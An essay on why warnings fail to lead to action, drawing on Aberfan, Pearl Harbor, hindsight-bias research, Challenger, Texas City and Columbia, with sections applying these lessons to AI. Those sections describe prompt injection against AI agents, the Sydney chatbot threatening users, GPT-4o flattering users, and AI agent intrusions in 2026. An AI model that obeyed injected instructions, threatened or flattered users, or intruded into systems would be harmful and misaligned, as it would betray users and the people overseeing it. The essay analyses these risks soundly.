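# Why clear warnings fail to prompt action, and what this implies for AI

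## How a warning becomes action, and how to judge one that was ignored

A clear warning is a specific, reasoned statement of a coming harm that reaches people able to act while there is still time. Inquiries into disasters often find that such a warning was given but had little effect. Historians of intelligence, psychologists and organizational researchers explain this differently, partly because they study different stages between the first sign of danger and lasting protection.

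The disaster at Aberfan, a mining village in south Wales, is a plain example. On 21 October 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid down a hillside onto a junior school and a row of houses, killing 116 children and 28 adults. The tip stood on springs shown on the Ordnance Survey map, according to the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*, and the tips there had already slid in 1944 and 1963. In testimony reprinted on the American Geophysical Union's blog (AGU, 2016), W. R. King, a miners' union official, described looking at the tip in November 1963 and seeing a hole about 80 to 90 yards wide, with slurry that had run out a long way below it. The local council complained of "Danger from Coal Slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". The National Coal Board, which was responsible for the tip, had no policy on tipping. Two of its area engineers were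 feuding, and neither inspected the tip, though one claimed he had. The tribunal of inquiry listed a "failure to heed clear warnings" among the causes.

### The warning chain

Between a sign of danger and a lasting protection lie six steps, which together make up the warning chain. Different mechanisms break different steps.

| Step | What has to happen | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Someone sees a sign and takes it for a sign of danger | Noise; normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no harm |
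| Passed on | That person tells someone with the power to act | Organizational silence: employees keep back concerns because they expect speaking up to be useless or costly |
| Believed | The recipient takes the danger seriously enough to consider acting | The Cassandra problem, the difficulty of getting a correct warning believed and of telling it beforehand from an incorrect one; lack of precedent |
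| Owned | Some person or body accepts that acting is its job | Diffusion of responsibility: many could act, nobody has the task, and each is less ready to act |
| Decided | The owner commits money or authority | Costs that fall now against a harm that may come later; elections, careers and competition |
| Sustained | The protection stays in place after attention moves on | Decay of budgets, skills and interest between crises |

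At Aberfan people noticed the danger and passed it on. The chain broke at ownership, if not earlier, because neither engineer treated the tip as his to inspect. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described several of the same breaks in a passage that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces. He wrote that surprise includes the dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", as well as procrastination, decisions prolonged by internal disagreement, and people's inability to rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come.

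Even if each step is fairly reliable, most warnings can still fail. Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all six is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so roughly three warnings in four fail. Making one step perfect raises the chance of success only to 33%. For the whole chain to work 80% of the time, each step would have to work about 96% of the time.

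The steps in a real organization are not independent, though, because one cause can damage several of them. The Coal Board's lack of a tipping policy probably left workers unsure what to look for and the tip without an inspector. To see how this changes the 26%, suppose that half of all warnings arise in sound organizations, where each step works 95% of the time, and half in troubled ones, where each works 65% of the time. The average for each step is still 80%, but the sound organizations act on 74% of warnings and the troubled ones on 8%, which gives 41% overall. If all six steps always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 80%.

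Shared causes therefore raise the average chance that a warning leads to action, but they concentrate the failures in troubled organizations. The average is little help to people living below a particular tip, who need to know which kind of organization runs it. Fixing a shared cause also helps more than fixing a single step. In the troubled organization, improving one step's chance of success from 65% to 95% raises the chance of action only from 8% to 11%, while removing whatever holds down all six steps raises it to 74%.

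Improving one step can also weaken another. A rule that every concern must go to the top would get more warnings passed on, but it might make the people at the top more likely to doubt each one. If the rule raised the chance that a warning is passed on from 80% to 95%, but cut the chance that it is then believed from 80% to 60%, the chance of both would fall from 64% to 57%. These percentages are only illustrative, but intelligence services have faced this trade-off many times.

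### Signals, noise and unavoidable failures

Pearl Harbor is the standard case of a missed warning. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the United States had failed to foresee Japan's attack on its base in Hawaii in December 1941. She borrowed two terms from communications engineering: a signal is a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. She found that the Americans had the relevant materials but missed them because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Some reports pointed towards a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. The evidence was scattered across several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of it, secrecy kept some from people who could have used it, and nobody at the centre had put it together. Wohlstetter stressed that the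 wrong interpretations had good evidence behind them at the time.

One good signal rarely settles whether an attack is coming. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack this week at 1%, then receive a report of a kind that is ten times as likely before an attack as at other times. The chance rises to about 9%. A second, equally strong report from an independent source raises it to about 50%. If both reports come from the same informant, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at about 9%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, frames the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more, which depends partly on prior probabilities and the correlation between signals. The starting estimate matters a great deal, and it may itself be wrong. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book attributes the danger less to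 unskilled reading of signals than to "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on a few familiar threats.

Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), concluded from such cases that no reorganization will end intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgment wavers, and the reforms that follow one failure fade before the next. Unlike most inquiries, he attributed major failures mostly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less to analysts who overlook data.

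The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, an appointed devil's advocate and merging agencies, either take more time than leaders have or create new errors while fixing old ones. For example, a rule against relying too heavily on raw reports makes officials more likely to neglect them, and the reverse is also true. He gives an example of each mistake in his notes. Attention to the latest raw reports at the expense of finished analysis contributed to the American failure over the Cyprus crisis of 1974. The failure before the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973 was largely the opposite, because officials disregarded raw indications of war that contradicted the finished analysis.

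*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) restates the argument for inevitability: accurate signals will always be somewhere in the pipeline before a major failure, and failures will happen anyway. If that is right, finding an accurate signal afterwards is weak evidence of negligence, since a search would find one in any case. But the claim is about the long run. Even if some failures are bound to occur over many years, that does not excuse any particular one, just as the certainty of some road deaths does not excuse a particular driver.

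There is also evidence for Betts's view that better analysis alone would not be enough. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States predicted the attack, declassified much of its intelligence and sent the director of the CIA to Moscow. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* judges that the policy response still fell short of the warning. The article denies that this outcome is inevitable and offers as proof a correct forecast by the corporate intelligence team its author led at the time. But this is one practitioner's account of his own success, and a correct forecast is only an early step in turning a warning into action.

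Betts was writing about adversaries who hide their plans and can change them. His argument is a much weaker defence of officials when the hazard is physical and the signs stay visible for years, as they did with the coal tip at Aberfan, because there is much less noise to obscure the warning.

### Judging with the outcome known

Anyone who judges Pearl Harbor or Aberfan knows how it ended, and so can be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. Wohlstetter had remarked on this, writing that after the event a signal "is always crystal clear." Baruch Fischhoff devised a way to measure the bias, and he says in *Hindsight bias* that her book strongly influenced his doctoral work.

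In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff had students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. The Before group read only the passage. The four After groups also read a sentence stating the outcome. Each was told a different one, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

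In one run of the experiment, students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while students told that the British had won gave it 57%. A Gurkha victory got 21% from the first group and 38% from students told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all 24, people who had been told an outcome rated it as likelier than people who hadn't. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, with a range from 3.6 to 23.4. Being told that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At that rate, if an official had faced a 20% risk, someone judging the decision later would think the risk had been 33%.

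What the students believed about the outcome also affected which details they thought had mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, it scored 5.8 among students who thought the British had won and 4.1 among those who thought they had lost. This is a small example of Wohlstetter's point that which details look like signals depends on how events turned out.

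The After groups may simply have been learning, since a British victory is some evidence that the British had been strong all along. Fischhoff's further experiments largely answer this objection, because the students in them had no reason to use the outcome and it still affected their answers. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not known it, which is close to what a board of inquiry does, and the average rise was 8.7 points.

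The result is famous, but it has not replicated consistently. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, and two others, from 2024 and 2025, did not replicate it. The bias probably exists, but the doubling of the odds comes from short texts about distant events and should not be used as a correction factor for real inquiries. A shift of about ten points would not excuse the Coal Board either, because its defence would need the signs at Aberfan to have been faint, and the slides had left marks visible to the naked eye.

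### The cases that nobody collects

Even a judge free of hindsight bias would work from a skewed set of cases, because warnings become famous when disaster follows. Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings may pass unnoticed even inside the government, because it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted anything: "A non-event attracts no attention." A heeded warning may even look like an error. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost the advantage of surprise, the prediction turns out false and the analysts lose credit. Betts takes this paradox from a study of the 1973 war.

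Warnings that were wrong also disappear from the record, or survive as jokes. Betts retells one about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year worried people told him war was coming, and each year he denied it. He said he "was only wrong twice", so the warnings were wrong in every other year.

An invented example shows how much the missing cases matter. Suppose officials receive 1,000 clear warnings, of which 100 are correct, meaning that harm will follow if nobody acts. The officials act on 60 of the correct warnings and prevent the harm, but ignore the other 40, and 40 disasters follow. They also act needlessly on 90 of the 900 incorrect warnings. They have therefore heeded 60% of the correct warnings, and 810 of the 850 they ignored were incorrect. But a researcher who studies only the disasters will find an ignored warning behind all 40, and may well conclude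 that officials never listen. The 150 occasions on which officials acted all look alike from outside, because no disaster followed any of them.

Most of the literature on ignored warnings has this weakness to some degree. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, has collected cases of experts whose warnings were ignored. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, an account of a talk he gave, includes the Fukushima nuclear accident and Hurricane Katrina among his examples. His test for a sound warning is that it comes from a recognized expert who works from data and has invited other experts to prove the data wrong. The test is sensible, but nobody can tell from disasters alone how many mistaken experts would pass it. At the same event Clarke warned that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, far above the consensus figure he gave. Few people will remember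 that warning if it proves wrong, so later collections are likely to include it only if it comes true.

A fair comparison therefore has to start from warnings rather than disasters. Researchers would collect a set of warnings recorded before the outcome was known and follow all of them forward, including [the heeded and the mistaken](). For each warning, they would establish what else the recipients were dealing with that week and what probability they could reasonably have given the harm. They would then compare that probability with the cost-loss threshold, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would avoid. Protection is worth its cost above that threshold, so a precaution costing a hundredth of the loss is worth taking at any risk above 1%. For a heeded warning, they would also need some independent evidence that the harm would have happened without action. Few studies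 can meet all these requirements, and records of disasters alone can show at most how warnings failed to prompt action in those cases, not how often this happens.

Aberfan was itself chosen as an example because it ended in disaster, and there may have been other complaints about tips that never moved. The judgment against the Board still holds, because the complaint called for at least an inspection. An inspection would have taken little effort compared with the danger to a school full of children, and would have been worth making even if the council had probably been wrong.

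### Warnings about AI

Nobody can yet judge current warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) by their outcomes, because the gravest harms they describe have not occurred. The warnings come from academic researchers and nonprofit institutes, among others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, names four dangers: loss of control over systems more capable than people, misuse (to make biological weapons, for instance), war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian order. This is an argued warning, which reasons from present facts to a harm that has not happened. The chief facts are that developers understand little of how their systems work and have no robust means of steering them. A warning shot is an event, often a smaller harm, that shows a larger one is possible before it happens.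 People notice events more readily than arguments, but they still have to interpret them. *Will there be warning shots?*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book calling for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that a clear warning shot may never arrive. It says that a system able to kill everyone would not blunder first, and that people might draw a different lesson from a disaster involving a weaker system. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for example, companies could say that the world needed better AI for its defence. This argument may well be right, but it makes the warning harder to check, since years without a clear warning shot would not be evidence against it. People who receive the warning therefore have to judge the argument on its merits.

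## How repeated anomalies stop counting as warnings

Normalization of deviance breaks the warning chain at its first step, because people stop seeing a familiar anomaly as a sign of danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In each cycle of the process, engineers find an anomaly that the design did not allow for, analyse it and find grounds for thinking it tolerable, and managers declare it an acceptable risk. The accepted anomaly then becomes the baseline for judging the next flight, so a slightly worse one looks like a small change, even when it is far from what the designers intended.

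### The record of O-ring damage

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as a backup, sealed each joint between segments, known as a field joint. A layer of putty shielded the rings from hot gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected the gas to touch the rings.

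The joint worried some engineers before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, pressure bent its metal parts apart instead of closing them, which loosened the rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". In January 1978 he drafted a memo warning of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered. Marshall's managers did not accept until 1982 that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had bent. In March 1983, after hot gas had already damaged a ring in flight, NASA waived its requirement for a backup.

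| Launch | What engineers found | Why they thought it safe to go on |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | They blamed holes in the putty and began testing how best to apply it |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in a field joint and in the joint at the nozzle | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches had held in the laboratory |
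| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas had got past the primary ring in two field joints and heated a secondary ring | Thiokol thought the weather exceptional and called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary ring had lost 0.032 | They concluded that a weak leak test had missed a bad seal, and raised the test pressure |

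The 1984 calculation gave engineers a limit for damage that nobody had planned for. The worst erosion they expected was only 5% below the worst they had tested. The ring from the April 1985 flight then eroded by nearly twice the expected maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and this one hadn't. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, replied that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too. Marshall had responded to the erosion by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal requirement to resolve or explain a problem before flying. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's.

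The stronger leak test also made the damage more common, because the air pressure blew holes in the putty and hot gas came through them. As the test pressure on the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings went from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at both organizations knew about the holes but accepted them because the higher pressure at least showed that a ring could seal.

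In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three ways in which signals of danger lost their force. Some signals were mixed. After the damage of November 1981, seven flights had no known damage to a field joint, which suggested that the engineers had the problem under control. Others were weak because the circumstances, such as the cold of January 1985, seemed unlikely to recur. The rest became routine, and by late 1985 engineers took a damaged nozzle ring as a sign that the booster was behaving as expected.

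Each safe return also seemed to confirm that the risk was small, but 24 safe flights are weak evidence of that. A run of 24 would succeed about 79% of the time if the chance of disaster were 1 in 100 per flight, and about 38% of the time if it were 1 in 25. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one, and it is even weaker evidence about the safety of a launch in conditions that no earlier flight had met.

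Some people at Thiokol never got used to the damage. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that if the same thing happened to a field joint as had happened to the nozzle joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and people could die. Robert Ebeling, another engineer there, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, also a Thiokol engineer, requested closure of the O-ring problem, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error, but because of it the constraint did not come up in the review of Challenger's flight.

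### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit at the Florida launch site. This alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah, who held a telephone conference that evening with NASA staff in Florida and Alabama. Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes the call in detail, though the participants remembered parts of it differently.

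Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Cold rubber is stiffer, so Boisjoly worried that the primary ring would take longer to seal, and that by the time it failed, the joint might have bent too far for the secondary ring to take over. He compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. After the flight at 53°F, the grease between the rings was "jet black" with soot. In bench tests in 1985, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap widened, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes.

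Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had shown much more soot, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* points out that Thiokol's engineers had used the same data to support earlier launches, which weakened their case. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might be unable to launch until April.

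Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, a structures engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

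Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the motor was ready to fly. That evening he felt he had to show it was not ready, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Four years of accepting damage had helped put him in this position, because flights with damaged rings now counted as evidence in favour of flying, and anyone who wanted to stop the launch had to prove that this flight was different. Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

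### The flights left off the graph

The people on the call could have found better evidence in NASA's own records. They compared the temperatures of only those flights on which gas had damaged the rings, and saw nothing unusual because damage had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F. To learn whether damage was more common in the cold, they also needed to look at the flights without damage. A study of ignored warnings likewise needs to include warnings that people heeded.

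With all 24 flights included, as the Commission showed, the picture changes. All four flights with the joint at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%.

NASA's increase in the leak-test pressure on the field joints doesn't explain the pattern well. All four cold flights came after the increase, but so did eleven warm ones. All four cold flights had damage, compared with only two of the warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the same calculation gives a chance of about 1% that all four cold flights would be among the six with damage.

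However, the result depends on which joints one counts. The count of three damaged warm flights includes only damage to field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger. The Commission's flight-by-flight table also lists damage or heating in the nozzle joints of seven other warm flights. If these are included, half of the warm flights had some damage, and the probability that all the cold flights would be among the damaged ones by chance rises to about 9%. A manager who saw every flight on one graph, with all the joints lumped together, might still have doubted that cold mattered. To make his case, Boisjoly needed both the undamaged flights and the distinction between the two kinds of joint, and that distinction is easier to see now that everyone knows which kind failed.

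The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that a complete graph would probably have changed the decision. Aerossurance, which reports his view, adds that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had collected in one place by then. Even a complete graph would have shown no data below 53°F, so managers would still have had to judge the risk at a temperature they knew little about.

### Mistake or misconduct

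In the popular account of the disaster, managers under schedule pressure knowingly took a chance and broke safety rules. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she began her research expecting to confirm this account, since she was looking for a case of organizational misconduct to compare with others. She drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and on transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In the thirteenth month, she examined the three most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules in each case. She concluded instead that the disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

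Outsiders could misread NASA's practices. Waiving a requirement, for example, sounded reckless to members of the Commission, but at NASA it was a formal procedure with paperwork and signatures. People who had followed every procedure felt they had done all they could to make the flight safe.

The strongest support for Vaughan comes from the men who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that the rings' ability to seal in the first fraction of a second had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly at normal temperatures. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's manager for the booster motor, argued against the launch on the night of 27 January, but in December he had signed the letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. If even these men had accepted flights with some damage, it is hard to believe that only ambitious or dishonest managers did.

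Her account doesn't clear the managers entirely. The Commission cited a written NASA requirement to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which Marshall had apparently not done for the O-rings. Ebeling had also come to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, so not everyone accepted the damage. But Vaughan is probably right about the main pattern, and it is more troubling than the popular version. NASA transferred the managers who had made the decision, yet 17 years later it lost the shuttle Columbia after coming to accept another recurring fault.

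### When a near miss looks like safety

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It shows that a hazard exists, but people may instead take it as a sign of safety because nothing terrible happened.

In March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a column, and the escaping fuel formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring nearly 200. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, writing in Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), found that the same column had released vapour six times in the previous ten years. Any of these releases could have exploded if something nearby had ignited it. BP investigated each one, but the investigators never questioned the basic design. Hopkins explains this partly by what the company measured. Managers' bonuses depended on injury rates, which mostly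 reflect slips and falls, so six releases that injured nobody did not affect those rates. The site had also chosen not to spend money on remedies such as an automatic cut-off.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have examined the same tendency in experiments. In one, people judged the manager of an uncrewed space mission, whose decisions stayed the same while the outcome varied. They rated a manager whose mission had escaped failure by luck about the same as one whose mission had simply succeeded. Later experiments with Matthew Cronin used scenarios such as a hurricane and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk afterwards. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

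Asking what prevented the harm, and whether it would do so again, is a more reliable guide than either feeling. At Texas City, the absence of a spark prevented it, and no one controlled that. On the shuttle flight of April 1985, the secondary ring prevented it, but NASA had formally recognized more than two years earlier that this ring might not work in a field joint.

### Odd behaviour in AI systems

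In a 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry is normalizing deviance in its use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. One of his concerns is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. According to daily.dev's summary, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he argues that the large vendors acknowledge such weaknesses but deploy agents anyway under competitive pressure, and that people mistake the absence of successful attacks for security. They then skip precautions such as isolating the agent or having a person check its actions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) discussed the essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* because he himself worried that nobody would care about prompt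 injection until it had caused serious economic harm.

The comparison with the shuttle is apt, and in one respect a record without disasters is even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for NASA. Cold weather reached the launch pad by chance, whereas attackers look for the conditions in which a system fails. A year without a major attack may only mean that agents did not yet control anything worth stealing. But a company that knows about a risk and accepts it for the benefits isn't necessarily normalizing deviance. Showing that it is would require evidence that its standard has slipped, for instance that it now gives agents access it would have refused a year earlier, even though its protections have not improved.

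Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, doubts that odd behaviour will ever alarm people who are not already worried. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* he argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He thinks people who promise to worry once they see a warning shot are reasoning in a circle, since they will count an event as one only if it convinces them. His example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened users in 2023. People found the threats funny because everyone knew Sydney could not carry them out. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch, and users made memes and songs about it. Similar personas later appeared in other companies' models, which Branwen takes as a sign that the patches had fixed nothing fundamental.

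He is right that people have to interpret events, but their interpretations need not be arbitrary. He compares Sydney to a small child who threatens to kill someone. Adults laugh because they expect the child to grow up normally, while parents who have reason to expect otherwise find such stories chilling. The disagreement over Sydney is therefore partly about what later, more capable systems will be like, and people can gather evidence on that. They could also say in advance which behaviour would change their minds, which would make that behaviour harder to dismiss later.

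A case from 2025 partly contradicts him. That April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests and users' ratings looked good. Like Boisjoly, the testers had an expert's unease that they could not quantify. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, which would change its practice as well as fix this one fault. But the fault was embarrassing, public and easy to reverse, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would treat a fault that only its engineers could see and that would take months to fix. The intrusions by AI agents into outside systems in 2026 are a different kind of test because they did real harm.

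Engineers can fairly reply that they learn from small failures. Commercial aviation became very safe partly because crews report minor errors and investigators use the reports to change training and equipment. NASA could learn this way too, and according to Vaughan it always halted flights to fix a problem that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. The O-ring damage was harder to act on because it was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate it.

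Even in aviation, people sometimes learn from a near miss too late. Two Japanese airliners nearly collided after an air traffic controller and the planes' automatic warning systems gave conflicting orders. Seventeen months later, in July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in Germany after a similar conflict. John Downer recounts in Risk&Regulation that the Russian crew had been trained to put the controller first, while the other crew had been trained to put the automatic system first.

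In these aviation cases, investigators could at least establish what had gone wrong. AI developers often can't, because they understand so little about their own systems. They can train a model to stop making threats without learning why it made them, and then they have no good way to tell whether they have removed the cause or only its most visible effect. NASA was in a similar position in January 1984, when one of its senior officials pointed out that it was flying booster motors whose basic design and test results it did not understand well.

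## How warnings are silenced inside organizations

An employee who notices a danger has to get the warning to someone with the power to act, and it may not get there for three reasons. The employee may withhold it, a manager may soften it or fail to pass it up, or a contract or threat may suppress it because the employee would lose money or a job by speaking. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, a ban on gagging clauses doesn't help when an engineer keeps quiet out of politeness.

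### Why employees keep concerns to themselves

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) sought to explain why whole workforces keep quiet about problems. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, traces this silence largely to managers, who dislike criticism and trust it least when it comes from subordinates. Many managers also assume that employees are self-interested, that senior management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. They therefore seldom ask for criticism, and employees conclude that nobody wants it.

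Employees may then overestimate the risk of speaking up. If a colleague objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, others may blame the objection, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. When employees stay quiet as a result, managers take their silence for agreement.

The figures on how common silence is are striking, but they are weak evidence. Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* reports that in a later study with Patricia Hewlin, they interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries, and 34 of them (85%) said they had felt unable to raise a concern. But having kept quiet at least once is little evidence of how often someone does so. NYU Stern's *Professor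 Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015) notes that the concerns ranged from ethics to improvements in workflow, so many of them were probably not warnings of harm. The third most common reason for silence was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) looked for the unspoken rules behind decisions to stay silent. They began with interviews at a large corporation, then used surveys to test whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere and helped to explain silence. They measured five beliefs (From the pages, *Implicit voice theories*, 2012): that a boss will take criticism of a practice personally, that people need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they should not go over the boss's head, that they should not embarrass the boss in front of others, and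 that speaking up will harm their careers.

People can follow these rules without feeling afraid. Speaking up can just seem "wrong or out of place", as Detert and Edmondson put it (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*). *'Be a Model, Not a Critic'* points out that employees also tend to rely on these beliefs rather than on formal reporting systems. A company that only opens a hotline may therefore hear very little. Most of this evidence comes from people's own explanations of their silence, which can't show how many of the withheld concerns were correct. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is more informative about that, because investigators could compare what engineers thought with what they said.

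### Columbia's missing photographs

Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Sally Ride, who sat on the boards of inquiry for both shuttle disasters, spoke of "echoes" of Challenger, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, a large piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they made three requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification* reprints the board's account of what happened to those requests.

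| Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the group that reviewed launch film, on 17 January | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center | On 22 January Hale asked a Defense Department representative to start planning, but this was not the designated contact |
| Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, on 21 January | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin phoned the Defense Department but said he was only gathering information |
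| Rodney Rocha, for the team assessing the damage, on 21 January | Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack told him the next day that the managers responsible for the orbiter were not seeking outside images |

On 22 January Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, what he and Hale had done. She asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike.

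The team thought its own request had been refused, although the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's call. One of its leaders had also heard that managers would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad to get the images it needed to assess the damage. Its computer model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's heat-resistant tiles. But the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was built for, and the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. The board observed that NASA normally required proof that a situation was safe, whereas these engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal the night before Challenger's launch.

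Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and cited the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day, an official in mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own directorate. Rocha declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data. He was following two of the rules that Detert and Edmondson later described: don't go over the boss's head, and don't speak without solid data. Other team members told the board that they had feared ridicule.

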